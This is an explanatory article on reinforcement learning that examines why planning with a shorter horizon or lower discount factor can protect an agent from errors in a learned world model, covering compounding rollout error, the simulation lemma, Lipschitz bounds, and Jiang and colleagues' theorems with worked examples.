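# Shorter planning horizons as protection against errors in a learned world model

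## What a planning horizon is and how world models are used

A planning horizon is how far into the future an agent looks when deciding what to do now. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot's control system or a computer program. An agent that can predict the future accurately and has time to compute does best to plan over the whole period in which it wants to do well. But most agents predict with a model built from limited data, so a longer plan includes more of the model's mistakes as well as more of the relevant consequences. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, have found that such an agent can sometimes achieve its own long-term goals better by planning less far ahead.

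Planning around the weather is an everyday example. According to *How Reliable Are Weather Forecasts?*, a page for schools from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, a five-day forecast is right about 90 percent of the time, a seven-day forecast about 80 percent, and a forecast for ten days or more only about half the time. Suppose a homeowner needs dry days to have her house painted. She uses the two-week forecast to schedule every job and books the painters, who charge for changes. Given that forecast, her schedule is the best possible, but it leaves a dry Tuesday unused because the second week was forecast to be even drier, and the second week turns out wet. Her neighbour wants his house finished just as much, but he plans only three days ahead and checks a new forecast every evening, so he uses the Tuesday.

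His method also has a weakness. If scaffolding takes two weeks to arrive and he never plans past Friday, he won't order it in time.

### States, rewards and discounting

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts each step in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. In the painting job, the state would include the weather and how much of the wall is finished, and the actions would be to wash, prime, paint or wait. The reward might be the payment for each finished wall minus the cost of wages and ruined paint.

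The agent tries to maximise the return, a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter much to the plan. A discount factor of 0.9 gives about 10 steps and a factor of 0.99 about 100. The equivalent in real time depends on how long each step lasts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of steps a tenth of a second long, for which a factor of 0.95 corresponds to 2 seconds. The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. With a factor of 0.9, about 35 percent of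 the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. A reward fifty steps away has half a percent of the weight of an immediate reward at 0.9 and about 60 percent at 0.99.

(The phrase has another use. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) it names a property of the task itself, related to how many steps of action a planner must search through, in problems with no discounting at all.)

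The best action in the same environment can change with the planning horizon. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an example in which the agent chooses one of three actions at the start and makes no choices after that. If only the next five steps count, the actions earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. If all later rewards are included with a discount factor of 0.9, they earn 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third is best if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future.

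### From data to a plan

An agent that knew exactly how its environment responds could compute the best policy from that knowledge. Usually an agent lacks this knowledge and has to rely on a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry mental "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions before taking them. The article also notes that researchers in computer vision, robotics and video generation now apply the name to very different systems. The term has no agreed meaning, but for planning it is enough to define a world model as a learned predictor of the state and reward that follow from an action in a given state.

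In a problem with few states, the agent can build a world model by counting. If it has taken an action in some state ten times and landed in state B seven times, it puts the probability of B at 0.7. It estimates the reward by averaging the rewards it received. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) built their models this way in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. When the data had no example of an action in a state, they filled in a middling reward and treated every next state as equally likely.

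Small samples produce false certainty as well as gaps. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability, and the agent has tried it twice. There is a 50% chance that both tries led to the same state, in which case the estimated model gives the other state a probability of zero. Counting outcomes doesn't work with camera images or dozens of sensors, so researchers train a neural network to make the same kind of prediction. The network can fill gaps using what it learned from similar states, though sometimes wrongly.

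An agent can use a one-step predictor to look further ahead by feeding each predicted state back in as input. It picks an action in the present state, predicts the next state, picks another action there, and so on. The resulting simulated sequence is called a rollout. An error in the state predicted at step three becomes part of the input at step four.

The simplest way to use the model is certainty-equivalence planning, in which the agent computes the best policy for the estimated model and follows it as if the model were exact. The agent gives equal trust to transitions it has seen twice and transitions it has seen a thousand times. Kaelbling and colleagues raised "serious objections" to learning a model first and acting on it afterwards. Gathering the initial data by random exploration may be dangerous, and if the environment changes later, an optimal policy can become a poor one without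 the agent detecting it. There is also a selection effect, because a planner that searches many policies for the highest predicted return tends to settle on one whose return the model overestimates.

### Two discount factors

Discount factors do two separate jobs, and the literature often writes both as γ.

The true discount factor is the per-step weight on future rewards that someone uses to judge the policy. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the discount factor in this sense "part of the objective". The planning discount factor is the number that the agent or its designer gives to the planning algorithm. It is a setting of the method, like the number of rollouts, and changing it does not change the goal. Jiang and colleagues call the two the "evaluation" and the "guidance" discount factor, and stress that the problem fixes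 the evaluation factor while the planner can choose the guidance factor.

The planning loss, which is used to compare settings, measures how much less reward the agent's policy earns in the real environment than the best policy would. The agent computes its policy from its estimated model with its planning factor, while the best policy is the one that would be best if the agent knew the real environment. Both reward totals use the true factor, and the loss is the gap between them at the starting state where it is widest. *POMRL* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, defines the optimal effective planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the planning factor with the smallest loss.

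Evaluation still counts late rewards at their full true weight when the planning horizon is short, so a planner that looks 10 steps ahead is judged on its rewards over 100 steps. If the model is exact, the only reason to plan with a lower factor is to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues' result, that a lower planning factor can reduce the loss when data are scarce, is interesting because it holds under this evaluation.

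### Four things called a short horizon

"Short horizon" can refer to any of four arrangements, and arguments about one often do not carry over to another.

One way to shorten the horizon is to plan with a lower discount factor. The planner still adds up every future reward, but the weights fade faster than the true ones. As the factor falls, the agent's choice can switch and then switch back. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right branch of a fork pays 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². This is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls back to 4.5 at γ = 0.9. The agent takes the left branch when γ is very small or very large and the right branch in between. If the true factor is close to 1, a planner with a moderately reduced factor takes the right branch and incurs the loss, while one with a drastically reduced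 factor avoids it by luck.

A truncated rollout stops the simulation after a set number of steps. The planner can count everything after the cut-off as zero, in which case a disaster one step later has no influence on the plan. Or it can bootstrap, which means adding a learned estimate of the total value of everything after the cut-off. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at expert level, bootstraps when simulating a game to the end is impractical. As *Reinforcement Learning* describes, a neural network supplies the expected result of the game from the position where the search stops, so the program can play for the final result while looking only a limited number of moves ahead. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a variant in which the planner runs a fixed, simple policy for a set number of simulated steps and then adds the estimate.

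*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains, for trucks in motorway traffic, that if the term added at the cut-off equals the true optimal cost of everything that follows, a plan of any length, even one step, matches the optimal plan over an infinite future. This holds only if the simulated steps, the added term and the definition of the optimal cost all use the same discount factor. In practice the added term is a learned estimate, so truncation with bootstrapping moves part of the risk from the world model to the value estimate.

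The neighbour in the painting example makes a short plan and remakes it at every step. The agent works out the best sequence of actions for the next h steps, carries out only the first, observes the resulting state, and plans h steps again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control, or model predictive control when the plan comes from optimising over a model. New observations replace old predictions before the errors grow large. The end of the plan also moves forward with each step, so the agent can later consider consequences that lie outside its current plan, though perhaps too late to do anything about them.

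Plan length still matters with re-planning, because the action taken now depends on the model's predictions through the last step of the plan. In *Certified World Models* (2026), a learned model controlled a two-link pendulum that had to swing upright, and the plan was remade as the pendulum moved. Returns peaked with plans of 41 steps, about half of the 82 steps over which the method certified the model as predictable. With a second model, returns peaked at 78 steps, against a certified 156. Plans of 164 steps or more never succeeded. The certified figure is at best a rough guide to plan length, because it did not beat a length found by ordinary tuning, and the test was graded inconclusive in the paper.

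Frequent re-planning also has limits that no choice of horizon length removes. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-step problem in which going down earns 20 for certain. Going up leads with equal probability to one of two places, and the second move that earns 30 in one place earns nothing in the other. A planner that commits to a whole sequence of moves in advance values going up at 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for seeing where it lands before choosing its second move goes up and earns 30. Re-planning after the first step does not help the first planner, because it has already gone down.

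Computer experiments on production planning suggest a need for longer plans. *Rolling horizon heuristics for production planning and set-up scheduling with backlogs* tested schedules that the planner revises as new demand forecasts arrive. Even with very uncertain forecasts, the plan needed to extend past the next revision, and the size of the forecast error had little effect on the best plan length. A likely reason is that setting up a machine takes up capacity, so today's decision still has effects after the next revision.

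In the remaining arrangement, the objective itself gives little or no weight to later outcomes, either because the true discount factor is zero or very low or because the goal ends after a few steps. An agent with such an objective is myopic, and some AI safety researchers have proposed training AI systems to be myopic. The other three arrangements are ways to pursue a long-term goal with limited knowledge or computing power.

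Given a perfect world model and unlimited computing time, an agent with a long-term goal would have reason to extend its plans to the full horizon of that goal, while a myopic agent would not, because its short plans already cover everything it values. Without those resources, the two can be impossible to tell apart by their behavior. For example, a planner with a true discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.5 takes exactly the same actions as an agent whose true discount factor is 0.5, if both use the same model.

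### Protection or blindness

Whatever the reason for a short horizon, the consequences beyond it still occur. The neighbour who plans three days ahead is safe from bad ten-day forecasts, but he also has no scaffolding. A short horizon may well protect an agent from its own errors in some cases and only keep real consequences out of the calculation in others. Which of these happens should depend on how fast the model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead, and on how much of what matters arrives late or cannot be undone.

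Mathematical proofs, small simulations and deep learning experiments provide different kinds of evidence on this. A proof establishes what follows from stated assumptions, such as equal sampling of every action in every state, but not whether a given robot or ministry meets them. In small simulations, the researcher knows the true environment and can compute the planning loss exactly. But the researcher also chooses the environment, and short plans will look misleadingly good in one without delayed disasters. Deep learning experiments use the kind of models that engineers actually build, but the true optimum is usually unknown, and changing the rollout length often changes the training data and value estimates too.

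Forecasting records, like the weather percentages above, measure how accuracy falls with distance in the real world. They don't show whether acting on the distant forecasts would have been worthwhile, since a forecast that is right half the time can still be worth acting on if canceling the scaffolding costs little. Case histories of policy made in small steps involve high stakes, irreversible effects and people who react to the policy, which the simulations mostly lack. But nobody can rerun those histories with a longer plan to compare the outcomes.

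## How prediction errors grow when a model is run forward

A world model that predicts the next step almost perfectly can still be useless fifty steps ahead, because each error in a rollout carries into all later predictions. Researchers call this compounding error, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists it among the field's open challenges.

### Inputs the model never saw in training

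*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how prediction errors grow in a simple video game, Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and gains 10 for each hit, plus another 10 if the bullet hits the column containing the target's bullseye, a white dot that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel of the next screen from nearby pixels of the current one. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single screen doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't reliably predict its next position. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

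Because the model predicts each pixel separately, it can draw a bullseye on both sides of the target or on neither. The real game never produces such a screen, so the training data contained no example of what follows it. The model therefore has little basis for its next prediction, which adds new errors and makes the following screen even less like a real one. Within a few steps the targets tend to vanish from the rollout, and a planner that relies on it finds almost nothing to shoot at.

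This model had the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type. Talvitie describes another model of the same type that makes the same mistakes on real screens. It still predicts sensibly from garbled screens, and its rollouts stay useful. One-step tests on real screens would not distinguish the two models.

### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on the damage from an inaccurate model is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it while proving that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy without an unmanageable number of trials. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as follows, for rewards between 0 and 1:

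$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s in the real environment, and V̂^π(s) is the return that the model predicts. Both use the discount factor γ. The largest error in the predicted one-step reward is ε_R. The transition error ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state, for the state and policy where that sum is largest. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so half of ε_T is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states.

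An error in a predicted reward affects only the step where it occurs, so reward errors add up over the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). After an error in a predicted state, every later reward may be wrong too. The model can make a state error at any step, and each one can change the predicted return by up to a whole horizon of reward, so the total error can grow with the square of the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this horizon-squared error a major issue in learning models.

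Suppose a model predicts every reward correctly but misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step. The table shows how large an error in value each bound allows.

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row the simulation lemma allows an error ten times the largest possible return, which cannot happen. Lobel and Parr traced the excess to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace another 1 percent of the probability at every step without limit. After a hundred steps, it would have misplaced all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree. At least 99 percent of the overlap survives each step, so at least 61 percent is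 left after 50 steps. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound using only these quantities can be smaller. A state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 1 percent chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true return is 100 and the model predicts about 50. The model's error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98. If the real environment has this transition and the model leaves it out, the model overestimates the return by the same amount.

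An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the policy that is actually best and overvalue the one the agent chooses. Both bounds fall steeply as the discount factor falls, so planning with a lower discount factor might help, though it underweights late rewards.

Cutting a rollout short also introduces error, because it leaves out later rewards. Kearns and Singh calculate how many steps are enough to bring the discounted return within a chosen distance of its full value. With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 percent of the largest possible return takes about 460 steps, more than four times the effective horizon. Without bootstrapping, a planner must rely on its model for all of those steps to guarantee this accuracy.

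### Errors that add up, double or shrink

The simulation lemma does not account for how far a wrong prediction is from the true state. For a robot arm, though, a prediction that is a millimetre off is much better than one that is a metre off. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that takes this distance into account.

Their bound depends on the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If K is 2, two positions a millimetre apart can be at most 2 millimetres apart after the same action. For a fixed sequence of actions, the error δ(n) after n steps satisfies

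$$\delta(n) \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

where Δ is the largest one-step error. Each step stretches the old error by at most K, and the model then adds up to Δ of new error. Both the model and the real system have a Lipschitz constant, and the bound holds with the smaller of the two. If outcomes are partly random, the error is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn the predicted spread of outcomes into the true one.

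Here is the largest error the bound allows if the model is off by up to 1 millimetre per step:

| Steps | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 5 | 5 mm | 31 mm | 1.94 mm |
| 10 | 10 mm | 1 m | just under 2 mm |
| 20 | 20 mm | 1 km | just under 2 mm |
| 50 | 50 mm | 1.1 billion km | just under 2 mm |

At K = 1, errors add up. For example, if the model overestimates the movement of a trolley on a level floor by a millimetre at every step, its prediction is 5 centimetres off after 50 steps, which may not matter.

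When K = 2, the error doubles at each step. An error of one millimetre would grow to about a kilometre in 20 steps, and in 50 steps it would exceed the distance to Jupiter. Halving the one-step error delays this growth by only one step. A pole balanced on its end behaves somewhat like this, because a small tilt soon becomes a larger one. A real pole hits the floor long before the error gets that large, so the true error stops growing, but by then the prediction is useless.

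At K = 0.5, the system settles towards a resting point. Each step halves the existing error before the model adds a new one, so the total stays below 2 millimetres however long the rollout.

The bound from Asadi and colleagues is exact for the simplest systems, which are deterministic and linear, so the errors in all three columns can occur. Asadi and colleagues also report benefits from limiting K while training a neural network. But if the real system does stretch distances, a model that damps them will make larger one-step errors.

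Discounting offsets this growth by giving later steps less weight. The weight on step n shrinks like γⁿ while the error can grow like Kⁿ, so the bound on the total error in value is finite only if γK < 1. If errors grow by 5 percent at each step (K = 1.05), the discount factor γ must be below about 0.95, which limits the effective horizon to about 21 steps. If errors double at each step (K = 2), γ must be below 0.5, which limits the effective horizon to two steps.

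### Measured rollout errors

In experiments, prediction errors often compound, but not always, and worst-case bounds often overstate the growth. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra found that how errors grow depends mostly on the system being predicted. They trained neural networks on a simulated system with three state variables and varied how strongly it damped or amplified disturbances. When disturbances died out, the prediction error quickly levelled off. The error became much worse as the system approached instability, and in unstable systems it grew too fast to plot.

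Other suspected causes mattered less. Random noise made errors larger but didn't make them grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on the growth as long as the researchers limited the system's amplification. The type of neural network could matter a good deal, but the best type often differed between tasks.

An error that levels off can still be too large. In most of the cases where Lambert and colleagues saw errors level off, the predictions were already useless for control by then. A model that always predicts zero can't be used for control, yet on the three-variable system its errors were comparable to the neural network's, presumably because the system keeps returning to values near zero.

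How fast errors grow also depends on the model's design. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs on simulated physics, games and robot tasks. Each model was given ten real steps and had to predict the next 90 with no further observations. One design, MoSim, learns equations for how positions and velocities change. Its error grew exponentially as rollouts got longer, while the errors of the other three depended much less on length. On a task with a spinning object, error fell in longer rollouts, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

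Yet MoSim was the most accurate design over 90 steps on three of the four rigid-body tasks for which Li and colleagues list results. For a rotating body, MoSim's mean squared error was about 0.0000001, compared with 0.0012 for the next best design. An error that starts tiny can grow exponentially for a long time before it overtakes one that is large from the start. So a designer can't choose a model for planning by the growth rate of its error alone, because what matters is the size of the error over the length of the plan.

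Talvitie tried to slow the growth of these errors by changing how the model is trained. The method runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the next real screen from the last screen it predicted, including any errors. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, an agent with a model trained this way learned to play well, while agents with conventionally trained models failed. With fixed bullseyes, where a perfect model was possible, an agent using the same planner did better with a conventionally trained model.

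Training a model on its own outputs can also teach it something false. If the targets have vanished from the model's predicted screen but are still in the game, the model learns that targets appear out of nowhere. Talvitie therefore trained a separate model for each step of the rollout. When he used a single model for all steps, performance collapsed as the training rollouts got longer, even though a perfect model was available. In random environments, the method can also count chance differences as errors. For example, a coin might land heads in reality and tails in the rollout even when the model has the odds exactly right.

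Song and Cai (2026) report both a worst-case bound and measured errors in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*. Their models predict the changing state of a network, such as a set of AI agents and the tools they call. They tested networks of 50 nodes in seven shapes, from a simple chain to a complete network, in which every node links to every other. In their bound, the counterpart of K ranged from 8.7 for the chain to 225 for the complete network. An error multiplied by 8.7 at every step would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 32 steps. With fixed links, the median measured error barely changed between steps 4 and 32, and the complete network had the smallest error at step 32.

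The bound is probably so loose because it assumes that every link and every layer of the model amplifies errors as much as possible at the same time. It also predicted failure poorly. Rollouts diverged in all three repetitions on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have most of the links, even though the factor there was only 24. None diverged on the complete network. Across individual runs, however, errors grew somewhat faster when the factor was larger.

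Rollouts were harder when the links also changed, because errors in the predicted links caused errors in the predicted nodes and vice versa. On these networks, models trained with changing links had about one-eleventh as much error at step 32 as models trained with fixed links. As in Shooter, accuracy many steps ahead depended on whether training had covered the situations that came up in the rollout.

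Song and Cai also measured how much reward a planner loses by relying on the model. The loss was much larger for 32-step plans than for one-step plans in every network shape, partly because a longer plan has more reward to lose. But even a small error can do harm if it changes which plan ranks first. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a planner will pick the best option if that option beats the runner-up by more than twice the largest error in estimated value. Suppose outcomes score between 0 and 1, the planner scores them correctly, and a prediction error of 1 percent per step adds up. The guarantee then holds for plans of up to 19 steps if the best option leads by 0.4, but only for one-step plans if it leads by 0.04.

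## The proof that a lower discount factor can give a better policy

A lower planning discount factor can prevent some wrong choices caused by errors in a world model, but it can also cause other wrong choices. Both effects appear in a problem with only two options.

### Safe or Wait

An agent can choose Safe, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, or Wait, which may give a reward of 2 after two steps. It knows the size of each reward but not the probability that Wait succeeds. It is a certainty-equivalence planner, so it treats the share of successes in three earlier tries of Wait as the true probability. The true discount factor is 0.95, so a certain reward of 2 after two steps would be worth 2 × 0.95², or about 1.8.

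Suppose the true probability is 0.4. Wait is then worth 0.72, and the agent should choose Safe. But 35 percent of the time, three tries produce two or three successes. After two successes, the agent estimates the probability at 0.67 and the value of Wait at 1.20, so it chooses Wait and loses 0.28 on average. Averaged over all possible data, its loss is about 0.10.

Now suppose the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.7. A payment after two steps then counts for 49 percent of its value, so the agent values Wait at no more than 0.98, even after three successes in three tries. It therefore always chooses Safe and loses nothing when its policy is evaluated, still with a discount factor of 0.95.

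If the true probability is 0.8, Wait is worth 1.44 and planning with the lower discount factor does harm. An agent that plans at 0.95 chooses wrongly only if it has seen one success or none, which happens about 10 percent of the time. An agent that plans at 0.7 still always chooses Safe and so loses 0.44. The table also includes a planning factor of 0.8, at which the agent chooses Wait only after three successes.

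| Planning factor | Expected loss if Wait pays 40% of the time | Expected loss if Wait pays 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 (wrong 35% of the time) | 0.05 (wrong 10% of the time) |
| 0.8 | 0.02 (wrong 6% of the time) | 0.22 (wrong 49% of the time) |
| 0.7 | 0 (never wrong) | 0.44 (always wrong) |

If the agent could be in either situation, planning at 0.7 beats planning at 0.95 only when the 40 percent case is at least four times as likely as the other. In that sense, the low factor works like a prior belief that waiting is rarely worthwhile.

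More data weakens the case for a low discount factor. With 100 observations and a true probability of 0.4, an agent that plans at 0.95 chooses wrongly about once in a thousand times, so a lower factor can prevent very few errors. If the true probability is 0.8, an agent that plans at 0.7 chooses wrongly every time, however much data it has.

### An earlier result in Tetris

Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, studied the effect before Jiang and colleagues did, but for a different kind of error. Their Tetris program made mistakes because it used approximate values for board positions, not because it lacked data about how the game works.

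A line removed late in a game of Tetris counts as much as one removed early, so the true discount factor is 1. When the program used that factor, it removed about 4,000 lines per game. With factors between 0.84 and 0.88, it removed just over 20,000. The best earlier programs of this type averaged about 6,000.

Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, from using the wrong factor, and an approximation error, from misjudging the value of positions. Lowering the factor increases the discount error but reduces the standard bound on the approximation error. In one of their examples, the true factor is 0.9 and each round of calculation misjudges values by up to 1 percent of the largest possible return. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at a factor of about 0.8.

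They didn't accept this as a full explanation, because the standard bound greatly exaggerates the approximation error when the discount factor is close to 1. At 0.999, the bound can be 1,000 times too large. Lowering the factor reduces this exaggeration, which could account for much of the apparent benefit.

Petrik and Scherrer's other explanation relies on how rarely Tetris gives rewards. A row is 10 squares wide and each piece covers 4 squares, so it takes 2.5 pieces on average to remove a row. They argue that approximation errors, in contrast, arise at every step. If so, a lower discount factor reduces the accumulated error by more than it reduces the reward the planner takes into account. This is plausible, but they left measuring how the errors are distributed to later work.

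### More policies can be optimal at a higher discount factor

Jiang and colleagues studied models that are wrong because the agent has too little data. Their first theorem concerns which policies a planner could choose. If the states, actions, rewards and discount factor are fixed but the transition probabilities can take any values, some policies are optimal for at least one set of probabilities, and others are never optimal. In the two-option problem, Wait can be optimal only if the planning factor is above 0.71. Below that, no data could lead the agent to choose it.

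Theorem 1 describes how the set of possibly optimal policies changes with the discount factor:

- At a factor of 0, the set contains a single policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties).
- When the factor rises, every policy already in the set stays in it, and new ones may join.
- At factors close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This requires that the best immediate reward is higher in some states than in others.

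With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal at a high enough discount factor.

To prove that policies never leave the set, Jiang and colleagues slow the environment down. Given a policy that is optimal in some environment at a discount factor of 0.5, they need an environment in which the same policy is optimal at a higher factor, say 0.9. They make a copy of the original in which nothing changes with probability 8/9 at each step, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent moves as it would have in the original.

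The agent now spends nine steps on average in a state before each move. Each of those steps multiplies the weight on later rewards by 0.9. Averaged over the possible lengths of stay, the weight falls by exactly half between one move and the next, just as it did in the original. The agent also collects the reward of each state again and again while it waits, which makes that reward worth five times as much. So every policy is worth five times what it was worth before, and the best one is still the best. In general, to go from a factor γ to a higher factor γ′, the probability of staying put has to be

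$$\alpha = \frac{1-\gamma/\gamma'}{1-\gamma}$$

and the value of every policy grows by a factor of (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′).

The proof of the last part of the theorem uses an environment with two states that the agent can never leave, one with a higher reward than the other. In every other state, the policy's action leads to the better of these two, and any other action leads to the worse one. If the discount factor is high enough, the permanent difference in reward outweighs anything the agent could gain immediately by deviating. This works for any choice of actions in the other |S| − 2 states, which gives the number in the theorem.

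The theorem doesn't establish whether the set grows gradually or suddenly. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 10 states and 2 actions. They kept drawing random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count grew gradually, and the curve they fitted reaches about 20 at a discount factor of 0.99. Their search probably missed most of the set, because random draws rarely produce environments as contrived as the one in the proof.

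### A bound with two opposing terms

Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues puts an upper limit on the planning loss. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and that it has observed n outcomes of every action in every state. If γ_eval is the true discount factor and γ the planning factor, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

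where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning factor.

The first term bounds the loss in value from planning with the wrong discount factor when the model is exact. The weights that the two factors give to a reward at step t differ by γ_eval^t − γ^t. If every reward equals the maximum, R_max, the weighted differences add up to R_max times the difference between the true and planning effective horizons. The term is zero when the two factors are equal and grows as the planning factor falls.

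The second term bounds the loss caused by an inexact model. For a given state, action and policy, the agent estimates the average value of the next state from n observations. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far this estimate is likely to be from the true average. The bound is proportional to 1/√n and to the range of possible values, which is at most R_max/(1 − γ). As in the simulation lemma, one-step errors accumulate over the planning horizon, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ), and the possible loss then doubles because the agent chooses between policies.

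The logarithm accounts for the number of estimates that could be wrong. A planner that compares many policies needs all of its estimates to be accurate, and the more policies there are, the more likely it is that at least one estimate is far off. As the amount of data grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the planning factor that minimises the sum rises towards the true one.

### The bound in numbers

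Take 10 states, 2 actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.99 and a failure probability δ of 5 percent. If the count includes all 1,024 policies and H stands for the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), the bound simplifies to

$$100 - H + \frac{5.2}{\sqrt{n}}\,H^2$$

Each extra step of horizon reduces the first term by 1 and increases the second by an amount that grows with the horizon, so the sum is usually smallest at an intermediate horizon.

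| Observations per state-action pair | Planning factor with the smallest bound | Planning horizon | Bound at that factor | Bound at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 100.2 | 11,669 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 10 | 95 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 30 | 85 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 96 | 52 | 52 |

No policy in this problem can lose more than 100. With 20 observations per pair, the bound is above 100 at every planning factor, so it is uninformative. *POMRL* gives a version whose second term is correctly zero at a planning factor of 0, since a planner that ignores the future doesn't use transition probabilities. This lowers the bound to 99, which is hardly more informative. Even with 10,000 observations per pair, or 200,000 in total, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 95.

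When Jiang and colleagues simulated environments of this size, losses were only a few points, and planning factors well below 0.99 did best with far less data than the table suggests. The bound explains the direction of the effect but doesn't give its size or a factor to use in practice. *POMRL* also warns that the bound may be loose and may not follow the true shape of the loss.

The two-option problem proves that a reduced discount factor can give a better policy, because its losses can be calculated exactly. Theorem 2 alone does not prove this, because a lower upper bound on the loss does not guarantee a lower loss.

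The number of possible policies, which Jiang and colleagues present as the new element in their bound, has little effect on these figures. Increasing it from one to all 1,024 raises the second term by 43 percent, while increasing the planning factor from 0 to 0.99 makes the squared horizon 10,000 times larger. The bound therefore favours a lower factor mainly because of the squared horizon, which was already in the simulation lemma. Arumugam and colleagues also report that the pattern of the bound hardly depends on how they estimate the number of policies.

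The first term is also pessimistic, since it allows for the worst possible environment. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) examines the loss from a short horizon when the model is exact. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for an environment with states, actions and rewards.) The loss depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, and on how much states differ in value.

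Suppose that a different action can shift at most 10 percent of the probability to other states, and that state values at the planning factor differ by at most 2 points. Their bound, as restated in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), then limits the loss from planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 to at most 16.5. The first term of Theorem 2 allows a loss of 90. If actions do not influence later states, the loss is zero and the agent can plan one step at a time. This applies to a website that recommends films if today's recommendation does not affect how users respond to tomorrow's.

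Lefebvre and Durand built these quantities into a new bound on the whole planning loss. The bound is tighter than Theorem 2 when the learned model is accurate enough, but computing it requires knowledge of the true environment, which the agent lacks.

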